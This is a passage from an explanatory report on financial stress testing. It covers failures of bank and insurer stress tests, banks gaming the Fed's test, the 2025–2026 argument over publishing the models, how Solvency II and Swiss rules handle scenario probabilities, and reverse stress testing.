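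In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) examined the part of the test that forecast losses on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. They found that OFHEO had never updated the model or its parameters while the rule was in force, and that the test assumed too mild a fall in house prices. Fixing only one of these faults would not have been enough. Lenders had loosened their standards since OFHEO built the model, so it would have predicted too few defaults even with a severe fall in prices.

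European regulators tested 91 banks in 2010 and failed seven, with a combined shortfall of only €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed in July, but in November Ireland had to ask for an international rescue, largely because of its banks' losses. Investors at the time were worried about the government bonds that banks held. The regulators had reduced the value of these bonds only where banks held them for trading, and banks held most of them for the long term.

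Eight of the 90 banks in the 2011 test failed. Dexia, a French-Belgian bank, passed with a projected capital ratio of about 10% in the adverse scenario, twice the pass mark, but needed a government rescue less than three months later. It depended heavily on short-term borrowing, and its lenders withdrew. The test measured banks' capital but not their ability to keep borrowing. The Spanish bank Bankia also passed, and Spain nationalised it in 2012.

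The US Treasury had backed US banks in 2009, but Europe had no common fund that could put capital directly into banks, and some of its governments were short of money themselves. By including a Greek default in the scenario, regulators would have admitted that one was possible and exposed losses that nobody had agreed to cover. These problems may explain the mild treatment of government bonds better than any technical difficulty does.

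The Fed's severe scenarios for 2022 and 2023 left out the danger of rising interest rates. The 2022 scenario kept short-term rates near zero, and rates fell sharply in the one published in February 2023. A month later, Silicon Valley Bank failed after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day, alarmed partly by its losses on bonds it had bought when rates were low. Signature Bank and First Republic also failed that spring.

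The bank in the worked example shows how this can happen. Its $20 billion of seven-year Treasury bonds, bought at an interest rate of 2%, would lose about 17% of their value if rates rose to 5%. That loss of about $3.5 billion is almost half the bank's capital. But the bonds have a risk weight of zero, and under some accounting rules the loss doesn't reduce capital until the bank sells them, which withdrawals can force it to do.

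Unlike Dexia, which passed a stress test before it failed, none of the three banks was in the Fed's 2022 test. Including Silicon Valley Bank would probably not have helped, because the test assumed falling interest rates, which would have raised the value of the bank's bonds.

The Levy Economics Institute argues that the same weakness remains. Higher long-term rates increase the income that the Fed projects for banks, while the capital ratio omits much of the losses on their bonds. The scenario also assumes that the Fed would cut rates in a recession, so it excludes a recession in which inflation keeps rates high. Barr points out that the Fed has tried other scenarios, including one with high inflation and a weak economy, but those results did not affect how much capital any bank had to hold.

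### Poor early warning

Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, reviewed stress tests of whole banking systems in *Stress-testing macro stress testing* (2012). They concluded that such tests were poor at giving early warning in calm times but could be effective in managing a crisis. In August 2008, for example, the International Monetary Fund reported that stress tests suggested Iceland's banking system was resilient. The country's three largest banks collapsed that October.

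Stress testing is difficult partly because banks look safest near the end of a boom. Borrowers are repaying, high property prices make their collateral look ample, and recent data contain few defaults for estimating models. The Fed tries to correct for this by requiring unemployment in the scenario to reach at least 10%, however low it starts. This makes the recession relatively harsher in good times, but the test still misses any kind of loss that the models leave out.

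A stress test can be useful without predicting anything. According to Barr, large American banks have raised their capital ratios from about 5% to 12% or more since the financial crisis, partly because of the tests. Other rules introduced after the crisis also required more capital, so the increase isn't due to the tests alone. The additional capital would absorb losses from an unforeseen recession as well as from the one in the scenario.

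### How banks game the test

Unlike an earthquake, a bank can respond to a stress test. In the late 2010s some banks began buying "macro hedges", contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the scenario. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars.

If the example bank buys a hedge that would pay $600 million in the Fed's recession, its capital ratio falls by 1.5 points in the stress test instead of 2.5. Adding 0.5 points for dividends gives 2%, which is below the 2.5% floor, so the bank's buffer is 2.5% instead of 3%. The bank can then pay its shareholders $300 million more.

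This would be reasonable if the hedge were certain to be in place in a recession, but the contracts were short-term, and Barr says renewing them would have become prohibitively expensive as the economy worsened. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

The low price of the hedges also shows how omitting probabilities can distort a bank's choices. The test gives full credit for a hedge that pays out in the prescribed recession, but the hedge costs very little because that recession is so improbable. A bank that wants a lower capital requirement will therefore buy protection against that exact scenario rather than broader protection that costs more.

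A bank can also change its lending. If the Fed's model assumes a 7% loss on all corporate loans, a bank may replace safe ones with loans that pay more interest but that its own analysts expect to lose 12%. This raises the bank's real risk without raising the loss the Fed projects. The better the bank knows the model, the easier this is. A regulator that used stress tests to restrict AI developers would face the same problem.

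### The argument over publishing the models

Banks have long complained that the Fed would not fully disclose how it calculates a capital requirement worth billions of dollars. For the example bank, each percentage point of the requirement is $600 million. In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would publish its models and seek public comment on them, and bank trade associations sued it the same month.

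In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for comments on its models, its framework for designing scenarios, and the scenarios for the 2026 test. It proposed to publish model documentation and scenarios every year and to consult on any material change to the models. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that the tests would start from banks' accounts at the end of September instead of December.

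The governors explained their votes in separate statements, each titled *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*. Bowman (2025), the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argued that disclosure was a matter of due process, since banks had faced large swings in their requirements from year to year and had no meaningful way to appeal. She added that secrecy made it hard for banks to plan and kept outsiders from finding mistakes in the models. Miran (2025), another governor, also expected public scrutiny to improve the models over time.

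Barr (2025) voted against the proposals. He expected banks to move into assets whose risks the models underestimated, and to make temporary changes to make their accounts look better. If many banks bought the same assets, the system would become more fragile. Banks would also object to whatever raised their requirements and keep quiet about errors in their favour, so each round of comments would tend to weaken the test. Once the Fed had published the models, it could not make them secret again.

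Barr also objected to changes in the models. In the 2024 or 2025 test, the new models for credit, market and operational losses would have left banks with capital ratios about one percentage point higher after the recession, or roughly $115 billion. The Fed said that changes to its revenue model would largely offset this. He doubted that the offset would last, because the new revenue model relies on banks' own estimates of some income and expenses, which gives banks a reason to be optimistic.

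Barr's main precedent is Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2013) described OFHEO's test as "fully disclosed" in *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure*, an earlier version of their study. The case shows that outside scrutiny doesn't guarantee a good model. It is weaker evidence that disclosure causes failure, because an undisclosed test could also have the faults they found, an outdated model and a mild scenario. Barr answers that yearly consultation will slow updates. That is plausible, but the Fed can prevent it if it has enough staff and is willing to overrule the banks.

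Banks used the macro hedges without having the full models, so secrecy did not prevent gaming, but they would presumably have found more such opportunities if they had had the models. The Fed acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase and, according to Barr, did not try to estimate by how much.

Barr would rather separate the tests from capital requirements. Most large banks would have a fixed buffer of 2.5%, and the biggest trading banks would hold more under other rules. The Fed could then run several scenarios without publishing them in advance, and use the results to question banks about their weaknesses. Banks would gain much less from gaming the tests, but capital requirements would fit each bank less closely. Sarah Flowers of the Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, called Barr's approach poor policy and inconsistent with the law, according to Banking Dive.

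The fairness argument for disclosure is strong as long as the test sets a binding requirement, because a bank should be able to challenge an error that costs it hundreds of millions of dollars. This is also a good reason to take Barr's alternative seriously. A test meant to find unknown weaknesses needs some surprise, which is easier to justify when a bad result leads to questions instead of an automatic penalty.

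### The rules at the end of 2026

On 4 February 2026 the Fed adopted scenarios close to those it had proposed. It kept banks' existing buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on the models (Bloomberg Government, *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams*, 2026). Barr dissented, arguing that the buffers were outdated and that the revised models had made the test too mild (*Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, 2026).

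The June results therefore had no effect on requirements (Campbell 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*). The banks' combined capital ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points, the smallest fall since the Fed introduced the stress capital buffer in 2020. In the 2024 test it fell by 2.8 points. The Levy Economics Institute attributes the improvement to higher projected revenue rather than lower projected losses.

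The Fed approved the final rules on 30 September by a vote of 6 to 1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will now seek comments every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. Banks with large trading businesses will face two sudden market shocks instead of one, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn). The second shock makes it harder for banks to prepare for just one set of market movements, though they will know both shocks in advance.

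From 2028 the Fed will also base each buffer on the average of a bank's two latest results. It expects the changes to reduce yearly swings in requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level. Averaging alone would halve the typical yearly change if results varied randomly around a steady level, because the change in a two-year average is half the difference between the newest result and the one from two years earlier.

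Averaging can do more harm when risk is rising. If the projected fall in the example bank's ratio went from 1.6 points one year to 3.6 the next, its buffer would be based on the average, 2.6. The bank would hold $600 million less capital than the latest test alone would require, and would not have to make up the difference until the following year, when a recession might already have begun.

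## Stated and unstated probabilities in stress scenarios

The Federal Reserve sets bank capital requirements using a hypothetical recession to which it assigns no probability. Ten years before its first such stress test, one of its economists argued that a scenario without a probability was no basis for a decision.

A bank's ordinary risk model draws thousands of possible market movements from a distribution based on past data and calculates how each would affect the bank's portfolio. Managers then look at a figure such as value at risk, the loss that the bank should exceed only 1% of the time. In the 1990s banks ran stress tests separately from these models, so managers had two sets of losses. Berkowitz (1999), in *A Coherent Framework for Stress-Testing*, objected that nobody knew how to combine them. A stress scenario might bankrupt the bank, but managers could not tell whether it was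 too unlikely to worry about. Berkowitz called this "statistical purgatory" and had heard of firms that ignored their stress tests because of it.

The remedy was to give each scenario a probability and include the scenarios in the risk model. If managers assign a 1% probability to a stock market crash, the computer draws from a crash distribution in about 1 run out of 100 and from the usual distribution in the rest. This produces a single distribution of losses, which regulators can compare with actual losses.

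That comparison is less helpful for rare events. If the true probability of a crash is 0.1% a year, the chance of 30 years without one is about 97%. If it is 1%, the chance is still about 74%, so 30 years without a crash would hardly distinguish the two probabilities.

Banks still had a reason to run the tests, because statistical models do not easily capture unlikely events that could cause large losses, as the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco noted in *Stress Tests* (2005). But Aragones, Blanco and Dowd were as critical as Berkowitz. In a 2001 article, quoted by the finance professor Riccardo Rebonato in EDHEC's *Stress Testing with Bayesian Nets and Related Techniques*, they wrote that if a test shows a firm would go bust, "we can't say" whether it should act.

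The Fed's later tests show that this claim is too strong, but it is hard to decide whether unemployment in the scenario should reach 10% or 20% without some idea of how likely each is.

### Building a probability from smaller ones

Rebonato wanted risk managers to state these probabilities and proposed a way to work them out. The manager draws a Bayesian net, a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects, and estimates how likely each event is given its causes.

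Suppose a country has a 2% chance of leaving the euro this year. Its largest bank has a 50% chance of failing if the country leaves and a 1% chance if it stays. The probability of a scenario in which the country leaves and the bank fails is 2% × 50%, or 1%.

A common objection is that people can't estimate conditional probabilities. Rebonato (2015) replied that you would struggle to give the probability that a car will hit you tomorrow, or that you will end up in hospital tomorrow, but you could make a fair guess at the chance of going to hospital if a car did hit you.

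The diagram also reduces the number of estimates needed. Ten events that may or may not happen have 1,024 possible combinations, so a full description needs 1,023 probabilities. If no event depends directly on more than two others, 35 are enough.

The manager still needs a probability for the event that starts the chain. If hackers disable a large cloud provider, engineers can estimate the chance that it stays down for three days. But the chance that hackers try is an input at the top of the diagram, so the manager can't get it from the net. Rebonato (2019), in *A financially justifiable and practically implementable approach to coherent stress testing*, aims only to estimate a scenario's likelihood approximately, which is probably as much as anyone should expect.

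*Bringing together stress testing and capital models* (2015), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, suggests filling in such a net with the correlations that European insurance rules already prescribe. Those rules combine probabilities and prescribed shocks.

### Solvency II: a probability target met with fixed shocks

Since 2016, the European Union's Solvency II regime has required insurers to hold enough capital to cover a 1-in-200-year loss. An insurer can calculate that loss with its own approved model, but most use a standard formula, which replaces much of the probability distribution with fixed shocks. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2014) sets out these shocks, which include a 39% fall in the value of listed shares in developed countries, before an adjustment for recent market movements, and a 25% fall in the value of property.

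Under the prescribed shocks, an insurer with €100 million in shares and €100 million in property would lose €39 million on the shares and €25 million on the property. The worst year for shares need not be the worst for property, so the formula uses a correlation of 0.75 between the two losses. The combined requirement is therefore √(39² + 25² + 2 × 0.75 × 39 × 25), or about €60 million, rather than the full €64 million. The insurer never has to estimate a probability, because officials did so when they chose the shocks and the correlation.

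For fire, the insurer must find the group of buildings within a 200-metre radius for which it has provided the most cover against fire and explosion, including terrorist attacks. The formula includes no percentage, and the insurer must assume that all of these buildings are completely destroyed.

The European circle is placed wherever the insurer has the most to lose, whereas the Lloyd's bomb is at a fixed address in Manhattan. A well-informed attacker who wanted to hurt that insurer would choose the same spot as the European circle.

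This rule is harder to reconcile with the 1-in-200 target. Suppose each cluster of buildings has a 1 in 10,000 chance of total destruction in a year. An insurer with one large cluster would suffer the prescribed loss once in 10,000 years on average, and an insurer with 100 equally large clusters about once in 100 years, yet both need the same capital for fire. The rule is a sensible limit on concentration, but the prescribed loss cannot be a 1-in-200-year loss for both insurers.

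### The Swiss formula

In Switzerland, insurers calculate a distribution of ordinary losses and then mix in scenarios with stated probabilities, much as Berkowitz proposed. The Federal Office of Private Insurance's *Technical document on the Swiss Solvency Test* (2006) gives the method. Written in terms of losses, the formula is:

*F*(*x*) = *p*₀*F*₀(*x*) + *p*₁*F*₀(*x* − *c*₁) + … + *p*ₘ*F*₀(*x* − *c*ₘ)

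*F*₀(*x*) is the chance that the loss in an ordinary year is no more than *x*. Scenario 1 has probability *p*₁ and adds a loss of *c*₁, and so on up to scenario *m*. The chance of an ordinary year, *p*₀, is the remaining probability. *F*(*x*) is the chance that the loss is no more than *x* after the insurer allows for the scenarios.

The formula assumes that at most one scenario happens in a year and that it shifts every possible loss by the same amount. The Swiss office acknowledged that a real disaster could also change the shape of the distribution, but ignored this for simplicity.

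Suppose ordinary losses follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100, and a single scenario adds 500. The table shows the 1-in-200-year loss (the European measure) and the average of the worst 1% of outcomes (the Swiss measure).

| Scenario's yearly probability | 1-in-200-year loss | Average of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| No scenario | 258 | 267 |
| 0.1% | 265 | 293 |
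| 0.5% | 344 | 395 |
| 1% | 500 | 503 |

The 500 in the last row follows from the scenario's 1% probability. In an ordinary year, a loss above 500 is five standard deviations out and almost never happens. In a year with the scenario, losses exceed 500 half the time, and half of 1% is 0.5%, or 1 in 200. If the scenario's probability is 0.1%, it accounts for only a fifth of that 0.5%. Ordinary years account for the other 0.4%, which is about how often their losses exceed 265.

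Two experts who agree about the damage but put its probability at 0.1% and 1% would therefore recommend capital of 265 and 500. The European measure also barely depends on the size of a very rare disaster. If the scenario with a probability of 0.1% added 5,000 instead of 500, the 1-in-200-year loss would still be 265, while the Swiss measure would rise from 293 to 743.

### Where the Swiss probabilities came from

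The 2006 document set the probabilities for nearly all the scenarios it mixed in. It gave a pandemic a yearly probability of 1%, an explosion at a chemical plant 0.5%, global deflation 0.1%, and repeats of six past market crises 0.1% each. The probability of reinsurers defaulting depended on which reinsurers the insurer used.

Insurers had to evaluate some other scenarios but leave them out of the formula, to avoid counting the same risk twice. The ordinary distribution already covered events like a panic in a football stadium, which affect each insurer according to its market share. The formula did include a bus crash on a company outing, with a probability of 0.5%, because one insurer might cover everyone on board.

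The terrorism scenario also had a probability of 0.5%, but it didn't describe a specific attack. Each insurer had to use the loss from whichever of the other scenarios it covered terrorists were most likely to cause. An insurer that picked the chemical explosion therefore counted that loss twice, once as an accident and once as an attack, which doubled its probability from 0.5% to 1%. If the loss were 500, as in the example, this would raise the Swiss measure from 395 to 503. The insurer's capital therefore depended heavily on the regulator's probability for an attack, although the insurer didn't need to know how terrorists would get into the plant.

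Cambou and Filipović (2013), in *Scenario Aggregation*, criticised this way of choosing probabilities as highly subjective. If the regulator revised its figures, capital could change substantially across the whole industry. The method also raises the capital requirement for every insurer with a loss in the scenarios, even if its own model is already cautious. But they noted that subjective scenarios avoid the errors that come from choosing the wrong statistical distribution.

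The 2006 document defined the regulator's figures as the probabilities that the scenarios occur, but Cambou and Filipovic (2013), in *Scenario Aggregation in the Swiss Solvency Test*, describe them as auxiliary probabilities that generally differ from the real ones. On that reading, the figures are weights for correcting a model that understates extreme losses, rather than estimates. An insurer could object that the resulting capital is too high, but not that 0.5% is the wrong estimate for terrorism.

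Swiss rules now allow other methods. Under the current text of the Federal Council's *AVO* (2006), the ordinance on insurance supervision, insurers must count scenarios towards required capital if their model does not represent them well enough. FINMA, the present regulator, decides whether to mix them in, have the insurer adjust its model, or impose a surcharge. FINMA's *SST 2024 Survey* (2024) still includes terrorism and pandemic scenarios. Scenarios amounted to an average of about 7% of life insurers' required capital before allowing for diversification between risks.

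### Measuring plausibility as a distance

Most regulators ask for scenarios that are "severe but plausible" and do not say how probable a plausible event must be. Breuer, Jandačka, Rheinberger and Summer proposed a more exact test in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (2009). They measured how far a scenario is from average conditions, set a limit on that distance, and searched within the limit for the scenario with the largest loss.

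Their measure, the Mahalanobis distance, takes account of how much each market usually moves and which markets tend to move together. Suppose share prices and property prices have a correlation of 0.8. If shares fall by *a* standard deviations and property by *b*, the distance *D* is given by:

*D*² = (*a*² + *b*² − 2 × 0.8 × *a* × *b*) / (1 − 0.8²)

If shares and property both fall by 2, *D* is about 2.1. If shares fall by 2 while property rises by 2, *D* is about 6.3, because two markets that usually move together have moved in opposite directions.

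Now suppose a bank loses 10 for each standard deviation that either market falls.

| Scenario | Distance | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shares fall by 3, property unchanged | 5.0 | 30 |
| Shares fall by 3, property falls by 2.4 | 3.0 | 54 |
| Each falls by about 2.85 | 3.0 | 57 |

The last row is the worst case within a distance of 3. The scenario in the top row is less plausible and less damaging than the other two, though it may look like the simplest and most natural stress test. Berkowitz noted that banks commonly wrote scenarios like it, with large movements in a few markets and none in the rest. In the middle row, property falls by the amount one would expect given the fall in shares.

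The search makes it harder for a bank to choose a scenario that suits its portfolio. But somebody must still set the distance limit, and the same distance can correspond to different probabilities. If market movements follow a normal distribution, about 1% of outcomes are at a distance of more than 3 from the average when there are two markets, and more than half are when there are ten. A regulator who wanted the same level of plausibility in both cases would have to change the limit.

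The method also needs reliable standard deviations and correlations. Banks can estimate these from decades of prices, but nobody has comparable data on terrorist plots.

### How detail and wording change a judgment

Without such data, officials have to judge plausibility themselves, and a well-written scenario can mislead them. A scenario needs detail, because an insurer can't calculate its losses from "a bomb somewhere in America". Yet each added detail makes the scenario less probable, since all the details must be true at once.

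Tversky and Kahneman showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) that people often judge a specific scenario more probable than a broader one that includes it. They asked some students for the probability of a flood in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983, and others for the probability of an earthquake in California that would cause a flood with the same death toll. The typical estimate was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood, although any such flood in California would also be a flood in North America.

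Professional analysts at a 1982 forecasting conference also made this mistake. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would also be broken off. Typical estimates were 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. The invasion made the break easier to imagine by supplying a reason for it.

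Each analyst saw only one version, so none knowingly ranked the longer story above the shorter one. Officials who review a stress scenario are usually in the same position, because they see only the detailed story.

Asking about frequencies helps people avoid rating a specific case as more likely than a broader one that includes it. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 65% of people gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. When the researchers asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made this mistake. A review panel could ask in how many of 1,000 years an event at least as bad as the scenario would happen, whatever its cause. This question also avoids penalising a scenario for details, such as the street address, that make little difference to the loss.

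Readers also attach different numbers to words such as "plausible". In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was in charge of such estimates at the CIA, wrote in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, and was surprised when a State Department official took the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

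Publishing definitions only partly solves this. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers sentences from reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses terms such as "very likely" with set numerical meanings. The volunteers tended to read the terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they could consult the definitions. Their readings were closer to the intended meanings when the number appeared beside the term in the sentence.

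A committee can agree that a scenario is "severe but plausible" while its members disagree about its probability by a factor of ten or more. The phrase makes the scenario easier to approve, but whoever uses it to set capital has to return to the disagreement about probability.

### Return periods in the Lloyd's cyber scenarios

The Lloyd's cyber scenarios for 2026 show how difficult it is to leave probability out. Lloyd's says it is not commenting on how likely they are, but it justifies some of its assumptions by their effect on the return period, which is a measure of likelihood.

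The defence is reasonable. Someone writing a ransomware scenario, for example, may have to decide whether the victims' backups also fail. Failed backups would make the losses larger but also rarer, and a writer with no view of how rare the event should be could keep adding misfortunes indefinitely. Lloyd's similarly tells syndicates that their own figures for 2027 should be realistic forecasts of the largest loss they anticipate, not an absolute maximum.

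It would be more useful to publish a scenario's intended return period, even as a wide range. Two syndicates with the same policies could agree that a scenario would cost each of them 500, but one could treat it as a 1-in-100-year event and the other as a 1-in-1,000-year event when estimating the 1-in-200-year loss for their capital returns. If their other losses were like those in the earlier example, the first would report 500 and the second 265.

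Lloyd's may have good reason to hesitate to publish a probability for a cyberattack. The figure would look more certain than it is, and syndicates might copy it instead of thinking about their own customers. A range such as "between 1 in 50 and 1 in 500" would show more of the uncertainty, but syndicates would be just as likely to copy it.

### A floor instead of an estimate

People who reject a precise probability can often agree on a minimum. Someone who has no idea whether the yearly chance of a crippling cyberattack is 0.3% or 3% may still be sure it is above 0.1%. Even Berkowitz accepted that regulators can reject a stress test as too mild without agreeing on exact probabilities, though certifying one as sound would require such agreement.

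Cambou and Filipović turned this idea into an alternative to the Swiss formula in which the regulator sets only a minimum probability for each scenario. If an insurer's model already gives the scenario at least that probability, nothing changes. Otherwise, the insurer makes the smallest adjustment to its distribution that meets the minimum, using a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

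Under the normal distribution in the earlier example, a loss above 500 has a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million. Suppose the regulator sets a floor of 0.1% on this probability. The insurer raises the probability of such losses to 0.1% and reduces that of all smaller losses in proportion, so its 1-in-200-year loss rises from 258 to 265. A competitor whose model already gives these losses a probability of 0.3% changes nothing, whereas under the existing Swiss formula it too would have to add the scenario.

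A floor works well for deciding whether a scenario deserves attention, but a very low floor lets in almost any scenario. For deliberate attacks, a floor can also go out of date. A group actively trying to obtain a weapon may justify a minimum of 1% this year, but the police may arrest its members next month.

Setting capital usually takes more than a low minimum estimate of a scenario's probability. If everyone agrees that the scenario in the example has a probability of at least 1%, the insurer knows that it needs at least 500. If they can agree only that the probability is at least 0.1%, the insurer knows that it needs at least 265, and whether to hold the other 235 depends on the probability they could not agree on.

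## Since 2009: reverse stress testing, from a defined failure back to its causes

A reverse stress test starts from the failure. A bank assumes that it has collapsed and looks for events that could have caused the collapse. It doesn't have to choose how severe a scenario should be, because only scenarios severe enough to cause the collapse count.

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then regulated British banks and insurers, made reverse stress tests compulsory after the 2008 financial crisis. An FSA discussion paper had already listed them in 2005 as a way to explore a firm's "point of failure", according to *Stress Testing A Regulators View* (Brough, 2017).

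### Why British regulators wanted them

In December 2008 the FSA complained that firms were still testing themselves against short, mild disruptions, and that most had not seriously challenged their business models. According to the news report *FSA plans reverse stress tests*, the FSA suspected that managers expected the authorities to step in if things got really bad.

In *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* (2009), Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's head of financial stability, recalled a meeting before the crisis at which officials asked why banks' stress scenarios were so modest. One banker replied that nobody had any incentive to show management a severe one. In a shock that large, the staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the government would have to rescue the bank anyway. Haldane admitted that events had proved the banker right.

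Calm years had also made the scenarios too mild. The FSA required banks to simulate a 1-in-25-year stress. In 2007 the worst British growth figure of the previous 25 years was −1.4%, but Haldane found that the average 1-in-25-year figure since 1857 was −3.8%. A reverse stress test doesn't require a choice between these figures, because a bank that would survive both must keep looking for a scenario that would make it fail.

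The FSA introduced the requirement in December 2009 and gave firms 12 months to comply (Langton, *FSA introduces reverse stress testing requirement*, 2009). During the consultation, the UK Actuarial Profession had called the name misleading, preferred "business model stress test", and argued that the FSA had made no case for applying the requirement to insurers (*Response to CP08/24*). The FSA included insurers anyway. The PRA still requires banks to run the tests (*Reverse stress testing*, 2023).

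Finance Train's *FSA Proposed Changes to Reverse Stress Testing* summarises the FSA's aim as helping a troubled firm survive long enough to regain confidence, restructure, find a buyer or close in an orderly way. The FSA did not expect to prevent every failure.

### Define failure, find causes, judge them, act

A firm starts by defining failure, which under the PRA Rulebook's *Reverse stress testing* (2010) is the point at which the market loses confidence in the firm and it can no longer do business. This can happen well before the firm runs out of money, as it did when Dexia's lenders withdrew in 2011.

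Next, the firm searches for causes. The FSA's *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011), a set of answers from its sessions with firms, advised starting with many scenarios and eliminating the less relevant ones. A scenario counts only if the business would fail despite everything managers could currently do to save it. The cause may be sudden, such as the discovery of a large fraud, or develop over several years. A firm could also fail by taking too little risk and losing its customers to competitors.

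The firm then judges how likely the remaining scenarios are. If the risk is greater than it is willing to accept, it must act, for example by improving an existing emergency plan or preparing a new one. The FSA said it would not turn the results directly into capital requirements, though it might raise a firm's requirement if the exercise exposed wider faults in how the firm managed risk.

*Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision*, published in 2009 by the Basel Committee, an international group of bank regulators, describes how reverse stress testing might have helped before the financial crisis. A bank with large holdings of complex securities backed by loans could have asked what would cause widespread losses on them, then checked whether its hedges would work when few people were willing to trade. Most senior managers had seen little value in such an analysis because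 the event seemed so unlikely.

### The likeliest way to lose a given amount

For market losses, an analyst can find the cause by calculation. *Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood* (2013) and *Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas* (2024) both look for the most likely market movements that would produce a loss above a set threshold.

Suppose a bank's loss is 2*x* + *y*, where *x* is a fall in property prices and *y* is a rise in interest rates, each in arbitrary units. The two are independent and normally distributed with an average of 0, and the standard deviation is 1 for *x* and 2 for *y*. The bank fails if its loss reaches 12.

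The probability density of any combination is proportional to exp(−½(*x*² + *y*²/4)), so the likeliest combination is the one with the smallest value of *x*² + *y*²/4. For a loss of exactly 12, *y* must equal 12 − 2*x*. Substituting this gives:

*x*² + (6 − *x*)² = 2*x*² − 12*x* + 36

This is smallest when *x* = 3, which makes *y* = 6. Losses above 12 require less likely movements, so this is also the most likely scenario in which the bank fails.

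| Scenario | Loss | *x*² + *y*²/4 | Density compared with the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = 6, *y* = 0 | 12 | 36 | about 1/8,100 |
| *x* = 4, *y* = 4 | 12 | 20 | 37% |
| *x* = 3, *y* = 6 | 12 | 18 | 100% |
| *x* = 0, *y* = 12 | 12 | 36 | about 1/8,100 |

One standard deviation of either factor adds 2 to the loss, so the bank fails after six standard deviations in total. Both factors moving by three standard deviations is far more likely than one moving by six. A bank that tested property prices and interest rates separately would miss the most likely way for it to fail. The calculation reverses the search for the worst scenario within a given plausibility distance, since it fixes the loss and minimises the distance.

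The answer depends heavily on the inputs. With the figures above, the chance of losing 12 or more is about 1 in 90,000. If the standard deviation of interest rates is really 4, the chance is about 1 in 270, and the most likely failing point moves to *x* = 1.2 and *y* = 9.6. In that case, the bank would have underestimated its risk and focused too much on property.

The assumption of a normal distribution may also be wrong. In August 2007 the finance chief of Goldman Sachs said the bank was seeing 25-standard-deviation movements several days in a row. Haldane preferred the simpler explanation that the model was wrong.

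*Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (Sparviero and Viola, 2026) offers a method that relies less on a chosen distribution. It specifies a fall in one market instead of a total loss, and estimates how the other markets would move by averaging their moves on past days when the first market moved by a similar amount. But a 30% fall spread over 60 trading days is only about 0.6% a day, and shares fall that much on many ordinary days, which may be a poor guide to a crash. An analyst can use weeks or months instead, but then has fewer examples to average.

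### Working back without a distribution

According to *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026), researchers have developed the quantitative methods mostly for market portfolios. For a fraud or a cyberattack, a firm can instead draw a tree of causes, with the failure at the top, and ask at each level what would have to happen first.

The FSA divided a bank's failure into a cause (such as heavy lending to a risky sector), a consequence (such as other firms refusing to deal with the bank) and an impact (such as the bank losing its income). A real collapse happens in that order, but a firm can start its analysis at any of the three.

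Suppose a bank can no longer do new business because its depositors are leaving. They might be leaving because of rumours about property losses, or because hackers have corrupted the records of their balances. The hackers would have to get into the main system, and the bank would have to be unable to restore the records quickly. The bank can check whether its backups are separate from the main system and time how long it takes to restore the records, without needing to know how likely hackers are to attack.

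Reverse stress testing resembles the fault trees in the Reactor Safety Study, but without the failure rates. It suits deliberate attacks because attackers also start with the result they want and work out how to achieve it. Inspectors of American nuclear plants reason the same way when they plan mock attacks. An AI developer could start from the theft of a model and work back to how it could happen.

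### The European exercise of 2026

Outside Britain, the method spread slowly. The European Banking Authority noted in its *Guidelines on institutions' stress testing* (2018) that only a few national supervisors required reverse stress tests, often just for recovery planning.

The European Central Bank (ECB, 2025) announced that 110 of the banks it directly supervises, which are the largest in the euro area, would take a reverse stress test on geopolitical risk in 2026. Each bank would start from a fall of at least 300 basis points (3 percentage points) in its ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets, then devise a geopolitical scenario that would cause it. In the previous test, every bank had started from the same scenario, and the resulting capital losses had differed between banks.

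The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) explains how the target was chosen. Among EU banking sectors that lost capital in a given year, the median fall was about 225 to 250 basis points over the past 15 to 20 years, a period that includes the global financial crisis and the euro area debt crisis. The ECB chose a somewhat higher figure, and about 20% of the banks chose a higher one still. The median describes a typical bad year but leaves out the good years, so the target has no return period.

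Many banks could reach the target and keep operating, so it is also not a failure in the British sense. For example, a bank with €60 billion of risk-weighted assets and €7.2 billion of capital would reach it by losing €1.8 billion, which would lower its capital ratio from 12% to 9%.

#### How far the scenarios varied

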